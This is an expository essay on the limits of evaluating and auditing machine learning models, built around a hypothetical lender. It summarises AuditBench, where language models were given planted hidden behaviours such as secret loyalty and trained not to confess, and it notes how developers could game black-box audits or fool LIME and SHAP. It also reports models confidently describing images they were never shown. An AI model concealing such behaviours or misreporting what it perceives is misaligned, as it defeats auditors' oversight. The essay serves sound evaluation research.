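Something similar could happen to Northfield if it started lending through an app for delivery drivers, whose income changes from week to week. Suppose drivers make up 20 percent of the new applicants but were only 1 in 10,000 of the old borrowers. Two models make identical decisions about everyone else and are wrong about 17 percent of them. The sound model is also wrong about 17 percent of drivers, but the faulty one is wrong about 97 percent. Among all the new applicants, the sound model would have an error rate of 17 percent and the faulty one 33 percent.

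A test on 1,000 old loans has a 90 percent chance of including no drivers. The two models would then give identical results, and an evaluator who considered them equally likely could do no better than guess. Her estimate of the error rate would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, 25 percent, at least half the time, and would then be wrong by at least half the gap of 16 points. Srivastava's lower bound generalises this argument. Let e be the share of affected cases in testing, d their share in use, and L the difference the fault makes to the error rate in those cases. For at least one of the two models, any method of estimating the error rate in use must have an average error of at least

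(d × L ÷ 4) × (1 − e)^m

| Share of drivers in the test data | Test cases | Lower bound on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.2 points |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3.9 points |

The actual error in the second row could be larger than 0.2 points, because Srivastava has not shown that any evaluator could achieve the bound. The third row shows that even a large test can be nearly useless if almost none of its cases resemble the new ones.

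Srivastava also proves, on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that there are faults no query-only evaluator with realistic computing power would detect. The work is a single-author preprint, and its models are worst cases built for the proofs. Srivastava accepts that the bounds don't show that ordinary trained models have such faults.

The preprint contrasts these limits with what an evaluator could do with a probe, a tool that examines the model's internals and flags inputs on which the fault is active. Suppose the probe catches 90 percent of those inputs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many test cases would be enough to estimate the error rate in use to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence.

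However, the comparison is uneven because this evaluator may see inputs from real use and the query-only evaluator may not. If the query-only evaluator had 740 fresh cases from real use, with their outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality would give her the same five-point margin. The probe's advantage is that it needs only the inputs, so Northfield could run it on this month's applicants instead of waiting years to learn who defaulted. The 62,000 figure is also probably too low. The proof treats every test case as evidence about the error rate on flagged inputs, but a probe would flag very few test cases if the fault were rare in testing.

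A lender that can limit the size of the shift recovers part of the guarantee. If all but 3 percent of Northfield's new applicants match the test population, and the error rate on that 3 percent is at most 80 points higher, the shift can throw its estimate off by at most 2.4 points. But the evaluator would have to know whom Northfield plans to lend to, and she cannot learn that by querying the model.

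### When the model may have trained on the test

Northfield set its 20,000 test loans aside before training. Developers of large language models often can't do this, because they train on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers. Scores on a hidden test set can also overstate how well a model handles new cases if developers repeatedly use the set to choose the best version.

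Talwar considers an evaluator who has a set of test cases with correct answers, which the developers may also have had, and who sees the model's outputs on those cases only. The evaluator assumes nothing about how the model works or how the developers trained it. Talwar proves that this evaluator can evaluate the model accurately only if a small number of different inputs make up nearly all the cases in real use.

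To see why, imagine two models that have both memorised the test answers. One gets every other input right and the other gets them all wrong. Their test results are identical, but their true error rates differ by the probability that a new case is not in the test set. Any error rate the evaluator reports must be off by at least half that difference for one of the models. Hardly any new applicant will match one of Northfield's old loans on every feature, so the difference is close to 100 percentage points. If Northfield's test loans had leaked into the training data, a perfect score on them would prove almost nothing about accuracy on new applicants.

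The result is less discouraging when people keep asking the same questions. Talwar mentions a transit agency's chatbot that often answers "How much is a monthly pass?" The question matters to passengers even if it appears many times in the training data, and leaving it out to avoid contamination would make the test less realistic. Language is similarly repetitive. In 4.2 billion words collected from Reddit, 1,000 distinct words account for nearly three quarters of the total, and 10,000 account for nearly 93 percent.

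Even then, old test cases are a poor substitute for fresh ones. If k different inputs cover most of the cases, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to k. For a task with 1,000 common questions, an evaluator who would need 1,000 fresh cases might need a million possibly contaminated ones.

Fresh cases with correct answers solve the problem, but they can be expensive. Talwar therefore considers an evaluator who can get fresh inputs without answers and query the model further. If the right answers follow a known pattern, the evaluator can use self-correction. Suppose a program should multiply numbers by some fixed amount. To check its answer for 7, she picks a random number r, asks for the answers for 7 + r and r, subtracts the second from the first, and compares the result with the answer for 7. A program that has only memorised the answer for 7 will usually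 fail this check. She still needs enough correct answers to determine the right rule, since a program could follow the wrong rule consistently. Creditworthiness has no such exact pattern, so Northfield couldn't check its model this way.

Evaluators already use a looser version of the idea when they shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't affect a model that knows the answer. Talwar cites research in which shuffling significantly reduced performance on several tests of language and vision.

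Contaminated tests may still be good enough to compare models. Talwar also cites a study in which image classifiers scored noticeably lower on newly collected photographs than on the familiar test, but mostly kept their ranking. A lender could use an old test to choose between two models, but it would need new cases to learn how many reliable borrowers the chosen model refuses.

### What each level of access permits

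Casper and colleagues distinguish five levels of access. In the table, weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Gradients show how a small change to each part of the input, or to each weight, would change the output.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Run test sets and search for failures by trial and error |
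| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | An interface for running any analysis on the model without copying it | Use gradients, examine activations and train the model further |
| White-box | The full model | Do all of the above and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, details of use and internal test results | Review methods and data, and design better-aimed tests |

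Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four. An auditor may have a company's documents without being able to query the model, or the reverse.

Gradients make the search for failures much faster. An evaluator with only queries can estimate a gradient by changing each part of the input slightly and seeing how the output changes. This takes six queries for an applicant with five features, but about 150,000 for an image with 150,000 numbers, and it gives only the direction of the next step. With white-box access, she can calculate the gradient directly. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box search methods as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. They accept that some of the best searches for failures in language models still rely on people writing prompts, but white-box methods find different kinds of failure, including ones triggered by text that looks like nonsense.

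Access to the inside also lets an evaluator examine parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because of how its developers trained the model or because a separate filter blocked the answer, and the two look the same from outside. An evaluator can also train the model further on a few examples to check whether it still has a harmful ability that the developers tried to remove.

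Finally, internal evidence could help to show that a fault is absent. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but it may still be there however many queries fail to find it. Casper and colleagues consider a language model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An evaluator could collect conversations in which it didn't do this. She could also train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt in this way, though a better classifier might succeed.

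Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside models, but it doesn't yet provide many findings that evaluators can depend on. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hope that it will, because two models can behave the same way for very different reasons. They require claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, to be reproducible, and to predict behaviour on new inputs. Many current claims don't meet these standards. Changing an internal feature that seems to control one behaviour often affects others too, or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case, a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests in chat data failed to generalise to web text.

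The main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine *el*. Suppose a researcher finds one internal unit that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in her examples is a man and every man is a doctor, she can't tell whether the unit responds to doctors or to men. Only a response to doctors would show that the model assumes a person's gender from their job. To find out, she has to run more queries, with sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs, even though she can see inside the model.

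Methods that tie a model's internals to concepts chosen in advance have done better. Lee and colleagues cite a system that assesses arthritis in knee X-rays by first identifying signs that medical experts had named. When experts corrected the signs it had identified, its assessments improved significantly. But lists of concepts made for one task don't transfer easily to others.

Outside-the-box access helps evaluators decide what to test. If they learn that the people who labelled the training data were unrepresentative, they can look for biases those people may have introduced. They can also avoid repeating the company's own tests if they have the results.

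Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces that never release the weights, secure rooms on the company's premises, and legal duties like those that bind financial auditors. They compare on-site audits to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Designing an interface that is secure but flexible enough for a thorough audit is an open research problem.

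### Why queries are the necessary minimum

Auditors still need to query the model. Cen and Alur argue that they should always have at least black-box access, because the same training data or training method can produce models that behave differently. An auditor who reads Northfield's files learns about all the models the developers might have ended up with, so she has to test the one in use to find out what it does. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

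They list several other advantages. Companies can allow queries without revealing their code or data. An auditor can test a model before anyone uses it and try situations that have not yet come up. The same test works on different kinds of model and still works after developers redesign one, so a regulator can apply one standard to a whole industry. To audit human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to ask each of them to assess a pile of applications, and they could hide their real preferences while the auditor was watching.

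Developers who know what a black-box audit will test can adjust an AI system's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place, as Casper and colleagues warn. Cen and Alur's claim that the results of such an audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice is therefore too strong, and they themselves list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping her test cases secret and checking that the version she tested is the one in use.

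One way to decide what evidence an audit needs is to treat it as a statistical test of a hypothesis. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring tool complies with the law, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The choice of presumption matters because whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but don't specify which presumption the auditor should start from.

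Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of men and 32 percent of women. If the employer hands over records for 50 men and 50 women, the eight-point difference could easily be chance, and a standard test would not reject the presumption that the tool treats both equally. With 1,000 of each, the same difference would be strong evidence against that presumption. An employer who benefits from a presumption of compliance therefore has a reason to provide as few records as possible. If the law instead presumed the tool to be biased until the evidence showed otherwise, the employer would want to provide as many as possible. Another difficulty is that a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If an auditor correctly presumed that a tool was fair, she could not expect a significant result however many records she collected.

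Cen and Alur doubt that auditors need more than queries and suitable test data to check compliance with a law about selection rates. They accept that auditors need more to establish what developers intended, whether the developers followed good practice, or what a person harmed by a decision should receive. Casper and colleagues put more weight on such questions and on rare failures, which is largely why they call black-box access insufficient. The two papers agree that queries are enough for an auditor who needs to know only how often a model selects women.

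### Audits in which researchers planted the fault

It is hard to measure how well auditors do on real models, because nobody has a complete list of the faults they should have found. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. Earlier work had produced only a handful of models with planted faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each had one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking a model about its behaviour rarely produced an admission.

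The auditor was also an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end, it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

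Three of the extra tools used queries in unusual ways. One gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, had the model write what a user might say next. The third supplied the first words of the model's answer. None of these helped when the agent had to write every prompt itself, but they were the three most successful tools when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent.

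| Tools | Access to the inside? | Correct behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and text continuation, with a second model writing prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and simulated users, with a second model writing prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and supplied first words, with a second model writing prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

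The last row shows the worst of the white-box tools. Others did better, and one that describes a model's activations in ordinary language beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But no white-box tool matched the three best query-only tools overall. On the group of models easiest to audit, the five white-box tools succeeded 46.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the white-box tools made almost no difference.

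Query-only tools had limits too. The best one succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. Its advantage was modest on models that had learned from examples, and largely disappeared on those trained most thoroughly not to confess. Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42 percent of all attempts, although the agent, unlike an auditor of a real model, knew that there was something to find and could make ten guesses.

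These results are good evidence that an auditor who can see inside won't always find more. They are weaker evidence about how much a more capable investigator could find there. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which turned up useful evidence when tested separately often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used them, sometimes it couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. A stronger model or a trained person might do better with the same tools.

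The comparison also gave the agent no access to records, as none of the 13 sets of tools included the training data or notes on how the researchers had made the models. For half of the models, the training data included thousands of documents describing the planted behaviour, so an auditor with access could have found it by reading them.

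## When a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons

The faults that researchers planted for *AuditBench* changed what the models wrote, so an auditor might catch them in the outputs. With other faults, the model gets every tested answer right but relies on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but has no stable connection with it. The model that had to tell wolves from huskies used snow as a shortcut.

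Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that separate groups of researchers study this problem under different names. One is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

### Two models with the same test results

Suppose Northfield has two simplified versions of its model. Version A refuses applicants who have missed two or more payments on earlier loans. Version B refuses applicants who applied through the website. In the years that Northfield's records cover, everyone applied at a branch except people with two or more missed payments, whom staff sent to the website to fill in a longer form. Both versions therefore refuse the same applicants from those years, as six of the test loans show.

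| Borrower | Missed payments | Applied | Version A | Version B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Branch | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 2 | 1 | Branch | Approve | Approve | Repaid |
| 3 | 0 | Branch | Approve | Approve | Defaulted |
| 4 | 3 | Website | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |
| 5 | 2 | Website | Refuse | Refuse | Repaid |
| 6 | 4 | Website | Refuse | Refuse | Defaulted |

The two versions make the same decision about all 20,000 borrowers in the test set. They therefore have the same accuracy, the same rates of each kind of error and the same gaps between groups. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know which version she is testing. By Bayes' rule, the odds she should give after seeing the results are

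P(A | results) ÷ P(B | results) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(results | A) ÷ P(results | B)]

Both versions would produce exactly these results, so the last bracket equals 1 and her odds do not change. Another million loans from the same years would not change them either.

Northfield then closes its branches, and everyone has to use the website.

| New applicant | Missed payments | Applied | Version A | Version B |
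|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Website | Approve | Refuse |
| 8 | 1 | Website | Approve | Refuse |
| 9 | 3 | Website | Refuse | Refuse |

If the new applicants differ from the old borrowers only in how they apply, Version A is still right about 83 percent of them. Version B refuses everybody, so it is right only about the 10 percent who would default.

### Shortcuts in medical images

This problem has occurred in medical imaging. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave et al., 2021) examined systems that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The systems relied partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on the position of patients' shoulders. They appeared accurate on images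 from the same sources as their training data but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

Delzer and Bender created such a shortcut to measure its effect. They used microscope images from two hospitals, showing healthy tissue and tissue to which breast cancer had spread. One hospital's images were pinker than the other's. They picked 1,000 images so that 98 percent of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98 percent of the cancerous samples came from the other. They trained a neural network on 800 of the images and tested it on the remaining 200.

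The network classified 198 of the 200 images correctly. On 6,800 further images, in which the hospital had no connection with the diagnosis, it was right only 55.3 percent of the time; guessing would have scored 50. For one combination of hospital and diagnosis, it scored 9.2 percent. Both of its mistakes on the first 200 were among the four images that broke the usual pattern, but few evaluators would draw conclusions from four images. The researchers deliberately made the pattern extreme, with 98 percent of images following it. When they made it lopsided for only one of the two diagnoses, accuracy fell less, from 88.5 to 75.4 percent.

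Multimodal models, which accept both text and images, allow a simpler check. An evaluator can ask about a medical image without supplying it. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues did this with six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*. *MedQA-MM* (2026) and *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) report similar comparisons for smaller, open models.

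| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| *JAMA* | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 175 from *NEJM* that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| *MedQA-MM* | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.0% | 56.6% |
| PMC-VQA, used in *LiteMedCoT-VL* | Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the journals' questions describe the patient and show the image, and a doctor might also reach the diagnosis from the description. The third row is stronger evidence. Clinicians had agreed that these 175 questions required the image, and some of the questions asked little more than what the diagnosis was. Guessing among five options would score 20 percent, and GPT-5 scored nearly twice that.

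Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20 percent, although the right answer was still on the list. It had apparently been using the familiar set of options as a clue, or memorised published questions. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 90.9 percent. So the model did use the images, but we can't tell from its original score how many of its right answers depended on them. GPT-4o, an older model, usually refused to answer without the image, which is better than guessing, so it scored only 3.4 percent.

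*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without visual input, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 60 percent with images and 45 percent without them keeps three quarters of its accuracy. But if guessing alone would score 25 percent, the model keeps only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57 percent.

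Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same test, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Its score doesn't show that it can read X-rays, because the questions contained enough patterns for a model to do well without them.

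Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and the four in that study, but the problem persists in this year's tests. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3 percent on 2,548 cases, and the three multimodal models that beat it scored between 58.2 and 68.8 percent. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models generally did better without the image than without the question text.

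Careful design can remove most of the clues. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions about CT and MRI scans, and their scores fell close to chance without the scans. The remaining margin above chance came mainly from cautious guessing. One medical model almost always answered that it saw no disease, so it was right about healthy patients but missed nearly all patients with disease.

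### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Nothing in Northfield's data favoured missed payments over the website, so the learning algorithm could have based Version B on either. The developers didn't choose the website. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models in each set had nearly the same test accuracy but varied more on harder tests. For example, models that detected eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

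Equally accurate models can also make different predictions about people in the test set, which researchers call model multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using data from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. They found the most accurate simple model for predicting who would reoffend and compared it with models whose accuracy was at most one percentage point lower. One of these models made a different prediction for more than 17 percent of people. For 44 percent of people, at least one of them made a different prediction from the best model.

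A short calculation shows why accuracy can't settle these disagreements. Suppose two of Northfield's models are each right about 16,600 of the 20,000 borrowers but disagree about 2,000. Let a be the number that only the first gets right, b the number that only the second gets right, and c the number that both get right. Then

c + a = 16,600 and c + b = 16,600, so a = b

There are only two possible decisions, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Since the models are equally accurate, each makes the right decision for 1,000 of the 2,000 disputed borrowers. Likewise, any two equally accurate models that make yes-or-no decisions have each been right in exactly half the cases where they disagreed.

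Northfield can cite its 83 percent as evidence that its model works for applicants in general. But that figure gives it no reason to prefer the model that refused a disputed applicant to the one that would have approved her. A reliabilist can correctly reply that Northfield has to use some model and that both make the same number of mistakes. The choice therefore needs a different justification. Northfield could prefer the model with the smaller gap between minority applicants and others, or send the disputed tenth of its applicants to a loan officer.

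Comparing several models also helps expose shortcuts. Versions A and B agreed on every old loan, but they would have disagreed on most applicants in the first week after the branches closed. Northfield could have noticed this at once if it had kept both versions.

### Changing the input and watching the output

An evaluator can also test the models on invented cases. She can take Borrower 1, who applied at a branch and had never missed a payment, and change only the way he applied. Version A still approves him, but Version B now refuses him, which reveals a difference between the models that 20,000 real loans could not.

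*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for models that classify text. Its experiments mainly use BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictions for this task's datasets often just add a negative word. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when "never" appeared, although sentences can contradict each other without it.

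The method has three main steps before any repair:

1. A language model reads examples from the training data, without their correct answers, and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each one as a small program that returns yes or no for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular answer in one part of the data and again in another part.
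3. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for that answer falls.

Ten patterns passed the second step. The third step showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of a particular answer tenfold in the data, yet neither model relied on it. A correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence of what a model uses, and the altered inputs supplied the missing evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where it found no shortcuts among the 13 word patterns it could test. They had expected this, since such words make a review positive or negative. They also used the confirmed patterns to retrain BERT. Its accuracy on a test designed to defeat one of the shortcuts rose by 12.58 percentage points, to about 65 percent.

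This is a strong reply to the argument from agreement, because it shows that queries can sometimes reveal what a model's answers rest on. It also makes the search less dependent on human hunches, since a language model proposes the patterns, but someone or something still has to propose the right pattern. In a dataset of online comments that the models had to classify as abusive or not, the method found patterns for six of the eight groups of people that human labellers had marked, missing "male" and "female". It can't find a shortcut that no simple program can detect, such as a writer's style, and it needs the training data, which an auditor limited to queries would not have.

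Changing one feature at a time can fail even when the evaluator suspects the right feature. Suppose a Version C refuses anyone who applied through the website or whose file has no branch number. Every website applicant lacks a branch number. If the evaluator takes one of them and changes only how he applied, Version C still refuses him because of the missing number. If she adds only the number, it refuses him because he used the website. Each test wrongly suggests that the changed feature doesn't matter, and she has to change both to see their effect.

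The altered cases may also be unlike any the model will receive in practice. No real application came through the website with a branch number, so the model's output for such an application might reveal little about how it treats real people. Text has a similar problem, because removing one pattern from a sentence usually changes something else too. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewritten examples and found that 94 kept their correct answer. They warn that their method measures the effect of the whole edit, which may be larger than the effect of the pattern alone.

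Images are harder still, because nobody starts with a list of their features. Delzer and Bender tried a method that examines a network's internals, maps which parts of each image influenced its answer, and groups similar maps together. It worked well on artificial pictures of coloured squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. On four of the nine datasets, they couldn't get usable groups, even though they already knew what the shortcut was. In one set of tissue images, the method grouped pictures by a black bar covering part of some of them, instead of by the hospital's colour. The researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated even their successes.

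The repair methods worked much better with information about which images contained the shortcut. One method raised accuracy on the balanced tissue images from 55.3 to 81.3 percent. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need that information. It alters each image until the network's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct diagnosis has really changed. If not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with the original diagnosis. It reached 78.7 percent and had the best results on six of the nine datasets, though it made no difference on the milder version of the tissue data. In the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data stood in for the expert, so the results assume an expert who is not misled by the same shortcut.

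### Explanations built from queries

LIME and similar methods run a model on many altered inputs and summarize what influenced a decision. Such a summary is faithful if it describes what the model does, and plausible if it convinces people. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built from queries alone are often unfaithful because they fail to identify which features caused the output.

SHAP, another widely used method, shares out a score among the features. It starts from a typical case, switches in the applicant's own features one by one, and records how much each changes the score. It then averages these changes over every order in which the features could be added. Let f be 1 if Version C refuses and 0 if it approves. For a website applicant compared with a branch customer, the share of the refusal that SHAP assigns to the website is

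½ × [f(website only) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(missing number only)] = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

SHAP attributes the other half of the refusal to the missing branch number, so it reveals a shortcut that changing one feature at a time had missed. But the calculation uses the model's outputs for two kinds of application that never occur: those made through the website with a branch number and those made at a branch without one. If Version C had approved both kinds, its decisions on real applicants would have been the same, and SHAP would still have divided the refusal equally. An applicant reading the explanation therefore couldn't tell whether the model refuses people with either feature or only people with both.

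Casper and colleagues add that a dishonest company can use these methods to hide the real reason for a harmful decision. Northfield, for instance, could add code that recognises the strange applications LIME and SHAP generate and scores those by missed payments alone. The explanations would then cite missed payments, while Northfield still refused real applicants for using the website.

Asking a language model to explain itself is no safer. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images that they had not supplied. On average, the models described the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. Their descriptions of scans and X-rays often included signs of disease and read like descriptions of real images. The team's small text-only model also gave reasons for its answers that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. These accounts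 were plausible, but they can't have been faithful, since the models had no image to base their answers on.

Counterfactual explanations avoid part of this difficulty. "You would have been approved if you had applied at a branch" describes two outputs of the model, so anyone who can query the model can check it. But many such statements are true of the same decision, and someone has to choose which to give. Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals reveal three kinds of failure.

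The first is discrimination. Suppose an employer tells Kenji that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. He may also have got it if he were white. The employer's statement is accurate and useful for his next application, but it leaves out his best reason to contest this decision. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second statement even if the first describes a smaller change. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A woman who isn't white might have got an interview only if she had been both white and a man, so changing either feature alone would not reveal the discrimination. If an employer is not allowed to use k features, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, or 31 for five features.

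The second failure is relying on a pattern that doesn't apply to the person at hand. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue. It rates Yaojun as high-risk, and the explanation is that his risk would be lower if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the rule makes sense for most people. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him good grounds to object, but only if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are related.

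The third is an error in the data or the calculation. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She will spot the mistake if the bank tells her that she needed a lower debt-to-income ratio and names a figure she already meets, but not if it tells her something else that is also true. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable than any explanation.

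Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy. Letting people choose the questions would prevent a company from giving only the explanations that suit it, and a case worker who had seen several refusals like Applicant 7's might soon think to ask about the website. But refused applicants, like the evaluator, would need to know which feature to suspect, and they would have far fewer queries than the evaluator to find it.

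### If the shortcut never fails

Suppose Northfield never closes its branches, and staff keep sending people with missed payments to the website. Version B will then be right as often as Version A for as long as Northfield uses it, and a reliabilist can say that its scores are just as worthy of belief. Polarised light is a good sign of water for dragonflies wherever there is no oil, and people rely on such signs too. Gu and colleagues call it shortcut learning if a model diagnoses pneumonia from a cough and fever instead of from the X-ray, but a doctor would also treat them as evidence of it. If the connection holds in every case the model will be used on, calling it a shortcut doesn't make the answers less reliable.

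Others would reply that the basis for a model's answer still matters, even if accuracy never falls. One reason is that people combine the answer with what they already know. Suppose a doctor has examined a patient and thinks there is an even chance of pneumonia. She then consults a model that is supposed to read the X-ray, and the result is positive. If the result is based on the X-ray and is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, whatever their symptoms, she should raise her estimate to 80 percent. But if it only reflects the symptoms, she has already counted that evidence and should stay at 50. If she doesn't know this and goes to 80 anyway, she will be far too confident, even if the model is as accurate as its makers claim.

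Fairness is another reason. According to Huang and Grote, Kenji could contest a rejection that depended on his race, however accurate the employer's model was overall. The website is different because no law forbids a lender from considering it, but an applicant with a good payment record could still reasonably ask why it should count against her.

The reliabilist's answer also assumes that someone knows the shortcut will never fail, and test results can't establish that. Delzer and Bender include a shortcut they didn't create, in images of ovarian follicles. The task was to tell resting follicles from growing ones, which differ in their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, and a rule based on size alone would correctly classify about 82 percent of the 1,507 images. The network scored 84.5 percent on its test images, but only 48.1 percent on the worst of the four combinations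 of size and stage. To predict where the network would fail, a laboratory would need to know that it relied on size, and that some resting follicles are large and some growing ones are small.

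## Whether people notice a faulty model when shown how it works

Expert review depends on people connecting what they see of a model's workings with what they know of the field. A laboratory would have to do this with the network that relied on follicle size. People often don't make this connection, and they follow the model even when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance.

The wolf and husky experiment had no sound model for comparison. A stronger experiment shows people both sound and faulty predictions, and randomly assigns some of them to see explanations as well.

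### Clinicians and a model that went by age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran such an experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each to be a cause.

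The clinicians assessed the first two patients without a model's advice, so that the researchers could measure their unaided accuracy. They then assessed six patients with predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. By random assignment, 231 clinicians saw only the predictions, and 226 also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the predictions.

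*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was going wrong.

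Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that level, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it, mostly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be nothing, a slight harm or a substantial benefit. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. A safer conclusion is that the experiment did not detect a benefit, and that even a recovery of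 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model.

Heat maps may still be worth having. Suppose a hospital's model is biased for a share p of its patients and sound for the rest. On the trial's estimates, its predictions help overall, without heat maps, as long as

2.9 × (1 − p) > 11.3 × p, which means p < 20 percent

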